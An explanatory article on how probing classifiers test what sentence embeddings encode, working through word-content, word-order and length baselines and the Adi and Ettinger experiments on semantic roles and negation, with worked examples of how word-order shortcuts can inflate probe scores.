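# Word-content and word-order probes as baselines for testing meaning in sentence encoders

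## Sentence encoders, probes and the problem of surface information

A sentence encoder is a model that maps a sentence of any length to a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called the sentence's embedding. The embedding might be 768 numbers whether the sentence has five words or forty, so a computer can compare two sentences by arithmetic. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of embeddings to find documents that answer a query, group similar texts, spot duplicates and supply a language model with passages to draw on. These uses work only to the extent that the embedding captures what the sentence means.

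Researchers cannot tell what information a sentence embedding contains by looking at its numbers, so they use probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict one property of a sentence from its embedding alone. If it predicts well on new sentences, the embedding contains information about that property. But meaning correlates with surface properties such as a sentence's length, words and word order, so a probe meant to detect meaning may succeed by detecting those instead.

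### How a probing experiment runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an encoder's embeddings record who bit whom. She collects sentences containing "dog", "man" and some form of "bite", and labels each one according to whether the dog does the biting. She runs the sentences through the encoder, keeping its weights fixed, and trains a classifier, called a probe, on most of the embeddings and their labels. She then tests the probe on the remaining embeddings, and its accuracy is the share it classifies correctly.

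*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, uses f for the model that turns a sentence x into a representation f(x), and g for the probe that maps f(x) to a predicted property z. The experiment trains only g. Belinkov then asks whether a hypothetical result of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be judged without a comparison. The usual first comparison is the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers. If 80 of 100 labels are "yes", a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 80%, so the probe should be compared with 80% instead of 50%.

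Many probing tasks also need a question as part of the input. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) join the sentence embedding to a word's vector and train the probe to decide whether that word occurs in the sentence. For word order, they join it to the vectors of two words, and the probe decides which came first. One probe can then cover a whole vocabulary, but the question words give it a second source of information.

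Probes are deliberately small. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* that if only a complex classifier can extract a property, it may be reconstructing the property from other information in the embedding, which makes it doubtful that the embedding captures the property at all. A probe's failure also provides limited evidence. Adi and colleagues work from the premise that a property no probe can predict is not present in a useful form. A probe's success shows that a classifier can extract the property, but Belinkov stresses that it does not show whether the original model uses it.

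### What an average of word vectors keeps and loses

The simplest encoder looks up a fixed vector for each word and averages them: with n words and vectors x₁ to xₙ, the embedding is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. This is the bag-of-words average, which papers also call CBOW, BOW or BoV. Take four made-up word vectors of two numbers each:

the = (1, 0), dog = (4, 2), bit = (0, 5), man = (4, 8)

For "the dog bit the man", the first numbers add up to 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10 and the second to 0 + 2 + 5 + 0 + 8 = 15. Dividing by five words gives the embedding (2, 3). "The man bit the dog" has the same five vectors in a different order, which doesn't change the sums, so its embedding is also (2, 3). The sentences describe opposite events, but no probe of any size can distinguish them using these embeddings, because its input is the same for both.

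The average does depend on which words the sentence contains. Replacing "man" with "cat", whose vector is (−1, 3), changes the average to (1, 2).

The loss of word order comes more from using fixed word vectors than from averaging them. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) describe averaging as still the standard way to build text embeddings, but modern encoders average contextual vectors. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, computes a contextual vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that depends on the other tokens in the sentence. "Dog" can therefore have different vectors in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", and the averages for the two sentences can differ as well. Some encoders don't average at all and, as Zhang and colleagues explain, use the contextual vector of the first or last token as the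 embedding of the whole text. The term "bag-of-words average" is best kept for averages of fixed word vectors, which lose word order because a sum is the same in any order.

### Words, order and roles

Length, word content (which words occur) and word order (which of them comes first) are surface variables, properties that a program can read from the string of words without understanding it. Semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event. When a dog bites a man, the dog is the agent and the man is the patient. Semantic role belongs to compositional meaning, the meaning a sentence gets from how its words combine.

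In an English active sentence, the agent normally comes before the verb. In a passive, the patient comes before the verb, and the agent either appears in a phrase with "by" or is left out, as in "Mary was hired", an example from *Patient-related constraints on get- and be-passive uses in English*. Relative clauses make word order an even less reliable indicator of these roles.

| Sentence | First noun | Agent of the biting |
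|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | dog | dog |
| The man bit the dog. | man | man |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | man | dog |
| The dog was bitten by the man. | dog | man |
| The dog that bit the man ran away. | dog | dog |
| The dog that the man bit ran away. | dog | man |

"The dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog" describe the same event with the nouns in opposite orders. The two sentences with relative clauses are a harder pair because they contain exactly the same words, with "dog" before "man" in both, but the roles are reversed.

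Adjacency is also an unreliable guide to a noun's role. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) gives the example "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", where "school" comes directly before "recommended" but the professor does the recommending. A noun can also have two roles in one sentence. In "the lawyer that the banker irritated retrieved the paperwork", which Stoops and Montag (2023) gave their readers in *Effects of individual differences in text exposure on sentence comprehension*, the lawyer is the patient of "irritated" and the agent of "retrieved". A role task therefore has to name a verb as well as a noun.

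Human readers also take shortcuts when interpreting sentences. Stella and Engelhardt (2022), in *Use of Parsing Heuristics in the Comprehension of Passive Sentences*, describe two that the psycholinguist Fernanda Ferreira proposed: treating the first noun as the agent, and choosing the event that is more likely in the real world. Given "the dog was bitten by the man", both lead readers to think that the dog bit the man, the first because of word order and the second because of word content.

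### One rule on two test sets

Suppose a test set has ten sentences about dogs biting men and men biting dogs, nine of them active and one passive. The dog is the agent in five and the man in five, so guessing scores 50%. The rule "the first noun is the agent" gets the nine actives right and the passive wrong, so it scores 90%. If four of the actives are turned into passives without changing who bites whom, the set has five of each and the rule's score falls to 50%, although guessing still scores 50%.

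A probe for meaning could reach 90% on the nine-to-one set using word order alone, as long as the embedding recorded which noun came first. Balancing the answers between "dog" and "man" does not prevent this, because the imbalance is between sentence types.

How much order alone can yield depends on the test set and on the embedding. Write p for the share of active sentences, and a for the accuracy with which a probe can recover from the embedding which noun came first. If its mistakes fall equally on actives and passives, applying the first-noun rule to the recovered order scores

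ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

The first term covers actives whose order the probe recovers correctly. The second covers passives whose order it gets wrong, so that it picks the agent by accident. With p = 0.9, the result is 86% when a = 0.95 and 58% when a = 0.6. With p = 0.5, it is 50% for any a, so a balanced set removes this rule's advantage even when the embedding records order perfectly.

Ordinary text is closer to the nine-to-one set. According to the corpus studies that Stella and Engelhardt cite, about 95% of written sentences and 99% of spoken ones are active. Stoops and Montag report 30,641 simple active transitive sentences and 10,533 passives per million words in a written corpus, and 5,054 and 404 in a corpus of conversations. Actives therefore make up 74% and 93% of the two types together. These shares are presumably lower than the other estimates because the active counts include only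 simple transitives. Either way, the first-noun rule will score well on test sentences sampled from natural text.

Balancing actives and passives still leaves a slightly longer shortcut, which is to treat the first noun as the agent unless the sentence contains "by". This rule uses one fact about order and one about word content, and it scores 100% on the balanced set of ten. Ettinger and colleagues noted in 2016 that fairly simple order heuristics could plausibly solve a role task built only from actives and passives. "The dog that the man bit ran away" defeats the longer rule because it has no "by" and its first noun is the patient of "bit". One could patch the rule again, though it is unclear at what point a long enough list of patches would amount to working out the meaning. The practical solution is to add sentence types until the simple rules fail.

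### Three kinds of baseline

A baseline is a score obtained without the information being tested. There are three main ways to get one for probes of meaning, and none can replace the others.

A researcher can replace the encoder with one that lacks the relevant information, usually a bag-of-words average, and keep the probe, labels and sentences the same. If the probe still beats chance on a task that requires word order, the words alone must help predict the answer, perhaps because dogs bite more often than men do in the test set. Ettinger and colleagues treat such a score as a sign that the dataset needs repair. A score at chance rules out word content alone as the explanation, but not word order. On the nine-to-one set, the average would score about 50% because each noun is the agent equally often, and a researcher with no other baseline would take a rival encoder's 90% as evidence of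 meaning. The method is still in use. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) proposes a new sentence encoder and includes averages of GloVe vectors, a standard set of fixed word vectors, among its baselines.

To test for surface information, the researcher trains further probes on the same embeddings to decide whether a word occurs (the word-content task) or which of two words came first (the word-order task). Such tests date from 2016, and by 2018 researchers were running them alongside tests of semantic role and negation. If the probes score poorly on order but well on role, the first-noun rule cannot explain the role score. With a = 0.6, that rule could not have produced 90% on the nine-to-one set. A good order score means the role probe could be using the rule, so the case for meaning then depends on how well the researcher balanced the sentences.

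Sentence length also needs a baseline. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) test whether embeddings reveal how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, a sentence contains. Longer sentences tend to contain more propositions, so a probe could pass by measuring length. They therefore use token count alone as a competing predictor, recompute each correlation with length held constant, and compare pairs of sentences that have the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions.

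Another baseline withholds the sentence embedding from the probe. For word order, Adi and colleagues train the probe on only the two words whose order it has to predict. Ettinger and colleagues replace the sentence embeddings with random vectors. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), a study of fiction, draws random vectors with the same number of dimensions and the same spread as the real ones and keeps the original labels. Any score above chance must then come from the labels or from the words the probe is given. Suppose the dog is the agent in eight of ten sentences and the man is the agent in the other two, and the probe has to classify each noun as agent or not. Half of the twenty correct labels are "agent", so chance is 50%. A probe given only the noun can score 80% by always labelling "dog" as the agent and "man" as not the agent.

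A chance-level score without the embedding rules out only that kind of guessing. Any improvement when the probe is given the embedding comes from the sentence, but it may reflect a word, the sentence's length or its word order as easily as its meaning. Belinkov also discusses a different control, an encoder with random weights. This encoder still receives the sentence, so its output can carry surface information that a random vector cannot.

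Any probing result should therefore be compared with the score that surface variables alone could achieve on the same test sentences. If the researchers didn't measure this baseline directly, a reader has to estimate it from how they built the test set, as with the nine actives and one passive. Only the margin above the baseline needs further explanation, and meaning is one possible explanation.

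## The first tests of length, word content and word order

Adi and colleagues introduced the length, word-content and word-order tasks in a paper that circulated in 2016 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017. Researchers at the time mostly compared sentence encoders by using their embeddings in applications such as sentiment classification or document retrieval. Such comparisons show which encoder suits an application better, but not what information its embeddings contain. Adi and colleagues instead tested the embeddings for the most basic properties of any sequence: its length, its items and their order.

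The simplest encoder, the bag-of-words average, scored far above guessing on length, even though dividing by the number of words seems to remove length. It also reached 70% on word order, which it cannot record. The length score turned out to reflect information in the embedding, but the order score mostly did not.

### How the tasks work

All three tasks use 200,000 Wikipedia sentences: 150,000 for training the probes, 25,000 for tuning them and 25,000 for the final test. Adi and colleagues chose sentences the encoders had already seen in their own training, to test each encoder on what were presumably its best embeddings. The scores therefore reflect favourable conditions.

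In the length task, the probe receives only the sentence embedding and predicts which of eight length ranges the sentence falls in, from 5–8 words up to 34–70. A classifier that always predicts the most common range, 5–8, scores 20.1%.

In the content task, the probe must decide whether a given word occurs in a sentence. The "yes" example is a word drawn at random from that sentence. Adi and colleagues first considered drawing the "no" word at random from the whole corpus, but found that this led probes to memorise some words as "yes" words and others as "no" words, without comparing them with the sentence. They therefore drew each "no" word from the words that served as "yes" examples for other sentences. For "the dog bit the man", "river" could be the "no" word only if it was the "yes" word for another sentence.

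The order task uses one pair of words from each sentence, once in the right order and once reversed. For "the dog bit the man", the probe might receive "dog, man" with the answer "yes" and "man, dog" with the answer "no". The content and order tasks both have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so guessing scores 50%.

The probe is a neural network with one hidden layer, which Adi and colleagues tuned separately for each task.

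### The encoders and their scores

Adi and colleagues trained two types of encoder on a million Wikipedia sentences, each with embedding sizes of 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 numbers, or dimensions. One was the bag-of-words average, using fixed vectors from word2vec, a method that learns a word's vector by predicting the words near it. The other was an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a sentence into a vector and a decoder tries to reproduce the sentence from that vector. Both halves were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sentence one word at a time and update an internal vector at each step. The encoder's final vector is the sentence embedding, and the probing doesn't use the decoder.

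The tests also included skip-thought, an existing encoder trained to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. Its embeddings have 4,800 dimensions and it was trained on a different corpus, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

| Task | Guessing | Word average | LSTM autoencoder | Skip-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20.1% | 45–65% | 82–87% with enough dimensions | 82.1% |
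| Word content | 50% | best at 300 dimensions | best at 750 dimensions | 79.7% |
| Word order | 50% | up to 70% | up to 91% | 81.1% |

On word content, averages with 100 and 300 dimensions beat the LSTMs by a wide margin. An average can preserve its words in a form that is detectable, for example, by taking the dot product of a word's vector w with the embedding (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). If the word occurs once in a sentence of n words, the dot product contains the term (w·w)/n, plus terms from the other words that vary in sign and partly cancel. For random d-dimensional word vectors of equal magnitude, the word's own term is about √(d/(n − 1)) times as large as the typical total from the others. With 100 dimensions, this ratio is 5 in a five-word sentence and 2 in a 26-word sentence.

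The ratio fits the finding that content accuracy fell as sentences got longer, but not the finding that the averages did worse above 300 dimensions, since more dimensions should make a word easier to find. The probe may be the cause, because a wider input gives it more weights to fit with the same number of examples.

The LSTM's content score also fell when its embeddings grew from 750 to 1,000 dimensions, even though its decoder kept getting better at reproducing sentences. Adi and colleagues suggest that the larger decoder predicted plausible English well enough to rely less on word information from the embedding. How well an autoencoder reproduces sentences is therefore an imperfect guide to what its embeddings contain.

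### Why an average reveals sentence length

Adi and colleagues traced the length result to the embedding's norm, which is the vector's size, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Word vectors point in many directions, so they partly cancel when added. Longer sentences produce more cancelling, which brings the average closer to zero.

To see how fast the norm shrinks, write m for the average of the word vectors x₁ to xₙ. Its squared norm is the sum of all the dot products xᵢ·xⱼ, divided by n². Of these n² products, n pair a word with itself, and their typical value is V, the typical squared norm of a word vector. The other n(n − 1) pair two different words. If word vectors scatter evenly around zero, the products of different words average out to zero, which leaves

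expected squared norm of m = nV/n² = V/n.

The norm is therefore roughly √(V/n), so an average of 20 word vectors has about half the norm of an average of five. Real word vectors don't scatter evenly, and words in the same sentence tend to be related. If the average dot product of two different words' vectors is c instead of zero, the expected squared norm becomes c + (V − c)/n, which still falls as n grows but levels off at c.

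The formula may also explain why averages reach 65% but not the LSTM's 87%. In the simple case, the norm falls by 21% between five words and eight, but by only 5% between 30 and 33. Sentences of the same length also differ in norm because they contain different words. A probe can therefore use the norm to tell a short sentence from a long one, but the norm is much less useful for distinguishing between two ranges of long sentences.

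Adding word vectors without dividing by n should have the opposite effect, because the expected squared norm of a sum is nV in the simple case. *Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) repeated the tasks on a smaller scale with sums, and the norm did increase with sentence length. A probe on these sums scored 66% on length, compared with 90% for a recurrent autoencoder similar to the LSTM. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) reported 66.6% for averages on a version of the length task with a 20% baseline.

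The bag-of-words average is a suitable control for word order but a poor one for length. If longer sentences tend to have some property, a probe can predict that property from the average's norm, without relying on which words the sentence contains.

Newer encoders also encode length, and not only in the norm. *SPARTA* (2025), a study that uses paraphrases to attack image-segmentation models, examined embeddings of 790 texts from the SONAR encoder, normalised to remove differences of scale. One of the 768 dimensions had a correlation of −0.956 with text length, while 100 randomly chosen dimensions had an average absolute correlation of 0.20. According to the study, this dimension could make texts of different lengths look less similar in meaning than they are.

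Sentence length alone can also outscore a probe for something closer to meaning. In the 2026 experiment on counting a sentence's propositions, Li and colleagues found that the number of tokens correlated at 0.810 with the reference counts, higher than two of their three probes. With length held constant, the token count had no measurable correlation left, but the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, which shows that they had found information beyond length that was not evident from the raw scores.

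### Why an average scores 70% on word order

The norm cannot explain the order result, since it stays the same when the words change places. But the probe also receives the two words, and some words usually come before others. In English, "the" tends to come before the nouns in a sentence, and "what" near the start. If one third of the test pairs always appeared in the same order and the rest had no preferred order, a probe that had learned these orders would get that third right and guess half of the rest correctly, for a score of 67%.

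When Adi and colleagues withheld the sentence embedding to measure this effect, the average's score fell by only about 3 points, so its 70% should be compared with about 67% instead of 50%. The LSTM's score fell substantially, so its embeddings do record order.

The remaining 3 points come from the sentence embedding, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the embedding stores word order. Adi and colleagues suggest that the other words in a sentence can indicate which order is more likely. For example, "did" comes before "you" in "what did you see" but after it in "you did well". An averaged embedding records whether "what" occurs, which helps a probe choose between the two orders.

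Ettinger and colleagues also attribute the 70% to regularities in the data. On sentences they generated to remove such regularities, averaged word vectors scored only 55.0%. They trace the regularities to the text used to train the word vectors. The probe could also have learned them from its own training data, which contained 300,000 ordered pairs, two for each of 150,000 sentences. Because word2vec gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, what the probe learned about "the" and "dog" would carry over to "the" and "wolf".

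The answers were balanced, so each pair of words appeared equally often with "yes" and "no". But the answer changed with the order in which the probe received the words, so a probe could still learn which order was normal. Because a probe can answer many of the questions this way without the sentence, a word-order score needs its own baseline.

### What changes when the words are shuffled

Adi and colleagues checked their explanation by shuffling the words of each sentence and repeating all three tasks with the original encoders, which were trained on normal sentences. In shuffled text, "the" is as likely to come after "dog" as before it, so knowing the usual order of a pair no longer helps. The order score for averaged word embeddings fell to chance, while their length and content scores stayed the same because shuffling doesn't change the average.

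The LSTM scored about as well on shuffled sentences as on normal ones in the length and word-content tasks, and slightly worse in the word-order task. Its encoder seems to record almost any string of familiar words, even one that isn't an English sentence. The decoder depended much more on normal word order. With 1,000 dimensions, shuffling lowered its BLEU score, which measures how closely the reproduced sentence matches the original on a 100-point scale, from 32.5 to 8.2.

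Skip-thought lost accuracy on every task:

| Task | Normal sentences | Shuffled sentences | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 82.1% | 68.2% | −13.9 |
| Word content | 79.7% | 76.4% | −3.3 |
| Word order | 81.1% | 76.5% | −4.6 |

The drop on order may occur because shuffling stops the probe from using the usual order of word pairs, because it makes the encoder work less well, or both. The drop on length is easier to interpret, because shuffling changes neither the number of words nor the words themselves. Adi and colleagues conclude that skip-thought's encoding is specialised for natural text.

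Even so, 76.5% on shuffled sentences is strong evidence that skip-thought's embeddings record order, since knowing the usual order of two words can't raise a score above 50% there. The evidence looks weaker on normal sentences. If word pairs alone would score about 67% for skip-thought too, its 81.1% is only 14 points above the baseline, compared with 26.5 points on shuffled sentences. The gap is smaller partly because the easy questions can be answered correctly from either the embedding or the word pairs, so subtracting a baseline can understate what an embedding contains.

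### Word frequency and distance

Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between words. In *Analysis of sentence embedding models using prediction tasks in natural language processing*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2017) reexamined their earlier results and found that word frequency and the distance between words affect how well the models encode content and order. Huang and colleagues give figures for both effects in their own, smaller experiment.

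Adi and colleagues' probe on summed word vectors got 97% of the content questions right for the 100 most frequent words, 71% for the next 400 and 60% for the 500 after that. Accuracy rose back to 71% for rarer words. The 97% may be weak evidence about the embeddings, because a very frequent word is usually present. If "the" occurs in 80 of every 100 sentences, it can be a "no" example for only the other 20, so a probe that always answers "yes" for "the" will usually be right. Adi and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing "no" words from the "yes" words of other sentences, but this does not remove it for the most common words. A probe that sees only the question word would measure how much of the problem remains. Conneau and colleagues avoided question words by training the probe to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained.

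Distance had a smaller effect on the order task. For the same sums, accuracy rose from 73% for adjacent words to 83% for words with three others between them, then fell to 70% for words further apart. A sum of word vectors, like an average, can't record order, so this pattern must come from the word pairs. In these sentences, the order of two words was apparently more predictable when three others separated them than when they were adjacent.

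Huang and colleagues also tested sums that include vectors for sequences of up to five words. These can record some order, since "dog bit" and "bit dog" have separate vectors, but they scored much the same as sums of single words. The scores therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that such representations contain a non-trivial amount of word-order information, because sums of single words contain none and scored as well. Their recurrent encoder's score of 78% does not look impressive either, since an encoder with no access to order scored 70% to 83%.

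### From word order to semantic roles

Adi and colleagues stated that their tasks measure how well an embedding preserves surface aspects of a sentence, not its ability to generalise about syntax or meaning. They expected that an encoder that does well on length and order would probably suit syntactic parsing, and one that does well on content would suit text classification. Testing for meaning would require further tasks, which they left to later work.

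Their order scores help estimate how well a probe could do on a test of meaning by using word order alone. On the test set of nine actives and one passive about dogs and men, a probe that recovers the order of the nouns from an embedding 91% of the time and applies the first-noun rule would score 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1, or about 83%. The 1,000-dimension LSTM could plausibly come close to that without recording anything about roles beyond word order.

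With the average, the rule scores 50%, because an average gives a probe no information about whether "dog" or "man" came first. The same calculation with the average's 70% wrongly gives 66%, because that 70% came mostly from pairs of words with a usual order, and these two nouns have no usual order in this test set.

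## Content and order measured beside semantic role and negation

In 2018, Ettinger and colleagues ran the word-content and word-order tasks alongside two tests of meaning, using the same sentence generator and type of probe for all four. The semantic role task tests who acted on whom, and the negation task tests which of two events is negated in the sentence. The four encoders that process words in sequence all scored at least 86% on word order, but none scored above 64% on semantic role, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the four scored above 96% on negation, although a probe could solve that task using word order alone.

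### A method from brain research

The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers to work out what a person is seeing or reading from a pattern of brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain this technique, called multivariate pattern analysis or decoding, with an example experiment. People in a scanner look at striped patterns in two orientations. The scanner measures activity in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, so a region of N voxels gives N numbers per viewing. The researchers train a linear classifier to identify the orientation from some of these lists of numbers, then test it on the rest. A sentence embedding is also a list of numbers, so researchers can train a classifier on embeddings in the same way.

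Neuroscientists had already used decoding to study semantic roles. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* summarises an experiment in which a linear classifier used activity in one part of the temporal lobe to distinguish "the truck hit the ball" from "the ball hit the truck". Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene published the experiment in 2015, and Ettinger and colleagues compared their own method to it a year later.

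Both truck sentences contain the same words, so word order can tell them apart but word content cannot. Frankland and Greene (2020) later controlled both content and order in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*. They used every combination of six nouns and eight verbs in which no noun acted on itself, giving 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 events. For each reader, they randomly made each sentence active or passive. Each noun was therefore the agent as often as the patient, and its position did not reliably indicate its role.

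Ritchie and colleagues warn that a classifier's success in decoding information from brain activity does not show that the brain represents that information. For example, classifiers can decode the orientation of stripes from the primary visual cortex, even though voxels are coarser than the columns of cells that respond to each orientation. Researchers disagree about what the classifiers are using, and one candidate is activity produced by the edges of the image. A probe can likewise use any difference between embeddings that predicts the right answer, so researchers have to build the sentences to exclude unintended differences.

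### The 2016 pilot

Ettinger and colleagues first described their approach in 2016, partly because existing tests of meaning had shortcuts. One popular test, SICK, contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. They cite a finding that a program could identify 86.4% of SICK's contradictory pairs just by detecting negation. They proposed listing what a reader learns from a sentence and testing for each item separately. For example, a reader of "the dog didn't bark, but chased the cat" learns that there was a chase, that the dog did the chasing and that there was no barking.

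Their pilot experiment tested whether probes could identify "school" as the agent or the patient in active and passive sentences, using 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences. Probes on two kinds of averaged word vectors scored 47.98% and 48.57%, compared with 91.15% for skip-thought. Probes on all three encoders scored 100% at detecting whether "school" occurred at all, so the averages had kept the word but not its role.

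The test set had only actives and passives, so the 91.15% is weak evidence of anything beyond word order. Ettinger and colleagues added relative clauses, more question words and stricter test conditions for the 2018 experiments.

### Five questions about a sentence

In the 2018 tasks, the probe receives a sentence embedding and one or two question words, then answers yes or no. The examples below use sentences from the paper.

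| Task | Question words | Sentence | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word content | recommend | The student called the man. | Does the verb occur? | No |
| Two-word content | lawyer, help | The women were being helped by the lawyers. | Do both words occur? | Yes |
| Order | lawyer, help | The women were being helped by the lawyers. | Does the noun come before the verb? | No |
| Semantic role | lawyer, help | The women were being helped by the lawyers. | Is the noun the agent of the verb? | Yes |
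| Negation | sleep | The professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping. | Is the verb free of negation? | Yes |

The order and role questions have opposite answers here because the sentence is passive. Each meaning task has a content task of the same form. The negation and one-word content questions are each about a verb, and the role and two-word content questions are each about a noun and a verb. Every sentence in the negation task has two verbs and one negation, so detecting "not" isn't enough to answer the question.

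Adi and colleagues identified their question words by word vectors. Different encoders use different word vectors, so Ettinger and colleagues instead used one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the word's assigned position and 0 everywhere else. They repeated the 2016 word-content task with both kinds of vector and found almost the same accuracy. But a one-hot vector carries no information about how its word affects an embedding, so the probe has to learn this from examples of every question word. To make that easier, they limited the question words to 14 lemmas, or dictionary forms, such as "help" for "helps" and "helped".

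Varying the question words also ruled out the linear classifiers common in neuroscience. A linear classifier adds a score for the sentence to a score for the question word and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Let a be the score for "the dog bit the man", b the score for "the man bit the dog", and d and m the scores for "dog" and "man". To identify the agent correctly in both sentences, the classifier needs

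a + d > 0 and b + m > 0, but a + m < 0 and b + d < 0.

Adding the first two conditions shows that a + b + d + m must be positive, and adding the last two shows that the same sum must be negative. No scores can satisfy both, so the probe needs a hidden layer that can combine the sentence with the question. The 2016 pilot could use a linear classifier because its question never changed.

### How the controls work

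The sentence generator uses fixed grammatical rules to turn an event, such as a professor helping a student, into a sentence. The same event can produce "the professor helped the student", "the student was helped by the professor" or "the student that the professor helped was sleeping". Because the program starts from the event, it can label every sentence without human annotators. All the nouns refer to people and every verb can take any of them, so no noun is an obviously more plausible agent than another.

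*CompEval Generation System* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018), the guide to the software, lists settings for voice, negation, tense and type of relative clause. Users can also cap the number of sentences per structural category so that the most common structures do not dominate as they do in ordinary text. The experiments allowed at most one relative clause per sentence to keep the sentences reasonably close to the encoders' training data.

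In the role task, the test questions use noun–verb pairs that never occur as questions in training. If "professor" and "help" were never paired in a training question, the probe cannot have memorised an answer for that pair and has to combine what it learned from questions that paired "professor" with other verbs and "help" with other nouns.

To safeguard the negation task, the generator inserts adverbs before both verbs, as in "not actually helping" and "totally sleeping", so that "not" is often separated from the verb it affects. Some adverbs appear only in the test sentences, so the probe can't rely on word sequences from training.

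The bag-of-words average should score at chance on order, role and negation, so it serves as a check on these tests. Ettinger and colleagues introduced this check because averages had scored 70% on word order in 2016.

They also replaced the sentence embeddings with random vectors and, in separate runs, the question words. The probes scored at chance on every task in both cases, so neither input was enough on its own.

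Each task has 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items. With 1,000 yes-or-no test questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so scores between roughly 47% and 53% are consistent with guessing.

### What each encoder scored

The bag-of-words average used word2vec vectors. SDAE, a sequential denoising autoencoder, is an LSTM trained to reconstruct a sentence from a corrupted version. Skip-thought appeared in two forms, one that processes the sentence forwards (ST-UNI) and one that joins a forward and a backward encoding (ST-BI). InferSent processes the sentence in both directions with LSTMs and keeps the largest value in each dimension. It was trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the embeddings had 2,400 dimensions.

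| Task | Word average | SDAE | ST-UNI | ST-BI | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word content | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Two-word content | 97.1% | 79.8% | 88.1% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| Order | 55.0% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Semantic role | 51.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% | 63.2% | 50.1% |
| Negation | 50.9% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 74.7% | 97.2% |

The word-vector average kept word content almost perfectly but scored at chance on both meaning tasks, semantic role and negation. Its high content scores make it a better check, because they show that the probe could find the words in the embedding and would probably have used them if they had predicted role or negation. It scored 55.0% on order, slightly above chance, which Ettinger and colleagues attribute to a small bias from asking only about noun–verb pairs. Random vectors produced no such advantage, so the bias must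 depend on the question words and the sentence's words together.

SDAE scored highest on role and negation, and ST-UNI scored highest on order. On role, SDAE and ST-UNI were within 1.4 points of each other, with ST-BI between them. Differences that small could easily come from the choice of test items, so the table gives no reason to rank the three on role.

ST-BI's low negation score is harder to explain. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that its forward encoding, with 1,200 dimensions, may be too small, or that the backward encoding interferes because it reaches the verb before the negation. But InferSent also processes sentences in both directions and scored 97.2%. It takes values from every position, which may preserve details that the final states of skip-thought lose.

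InferSent has the most uneven scores. It reached 100% on whether a verb occurs and 86.4% on order, but had the lowest two-word content score and a role score no better than the average's. The role score is surprising because InferSent's training task seems to require semantic roles. Whether "the man bit the dog" follows from another sentence depends on who did the biting.

### What a failed role test means

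A probe could hardly score 86.4% on order unless InferSent's embeddings contained a good deal of information about word position. InferSent's 50.1% is therefore unlikely to mean that the embeddings had lost the nouns or scrambled their order, an explanation that would be plausible without the surface tasks. The embeddings seem either to have lost how the nouns relate to the verbs or to encode that relation in a way that is hard for a probe to extract.

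The two-word content score of 70.1% is low enough that some nouns may be missing. Suppose the probe has usable word information for a share k of the content questions, answers those correctly, and guesses the rest. Then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.701, so k is about 40%. If it also answered 40% of the role questions correctly and guessed the others, it would again score about 70%. Missing words could therefore lower a perfect role score to 70%, but they would not explain the remaining fall to 50%.

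An embedding might still be missing other words. The content tasks test only for nouns and verbs, but "the lawyer helped the woman" and "the lawyer was helped by the woman" differ only in "was" and "by". In a relative clause, "that" also matters. An embedding could record that "lawyer" came before "help" but lose the small words needed to work out the roles. Testing for those words would show whether a failure to identify roles comes from poor composition or missing grammatical information.

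The probe may also have had too little data. Its hidden layer is as wide as its input, so it had more than 5.7 million weights to fit with 4,000 examples. The same design learned order and negation well, but role may take more examples to learn, particularly when the test pairs are new. The experiment shows that this probe could not extract roles from InferSent's embeddings, but it doesn't show that the embeddings don't contain them.

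### Whether order could explain the role scores

A successful role test requires a different check, because the probe might be using word order as a shortcut, which a chance score from the average cannot exclude. The sentences have to break the link between order and role instead. The three sentences about the professor helping the student do this exactly:

| Sentence | Noun | Before "help"? | Agent of "help"? |
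|---|---|---|---|
| The professor helped the student. | professor | Yes | Yes |
| The professor helped the student. | student | No | No |
| The student was helped by the professor. | student | Yes | No |
| The student was helped by the professor. | professor | No | Yes |
| The student that the professor helped was sleeping. | student | Yes | No |
| The student that the professor helped was sleeping. | professor | Yes | Yes |

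The two answers agree in three of six rows, so the rule "a noun before the verb is its agent" scores 50%. The full dataset contains other structures and may not be as evenly balanced.

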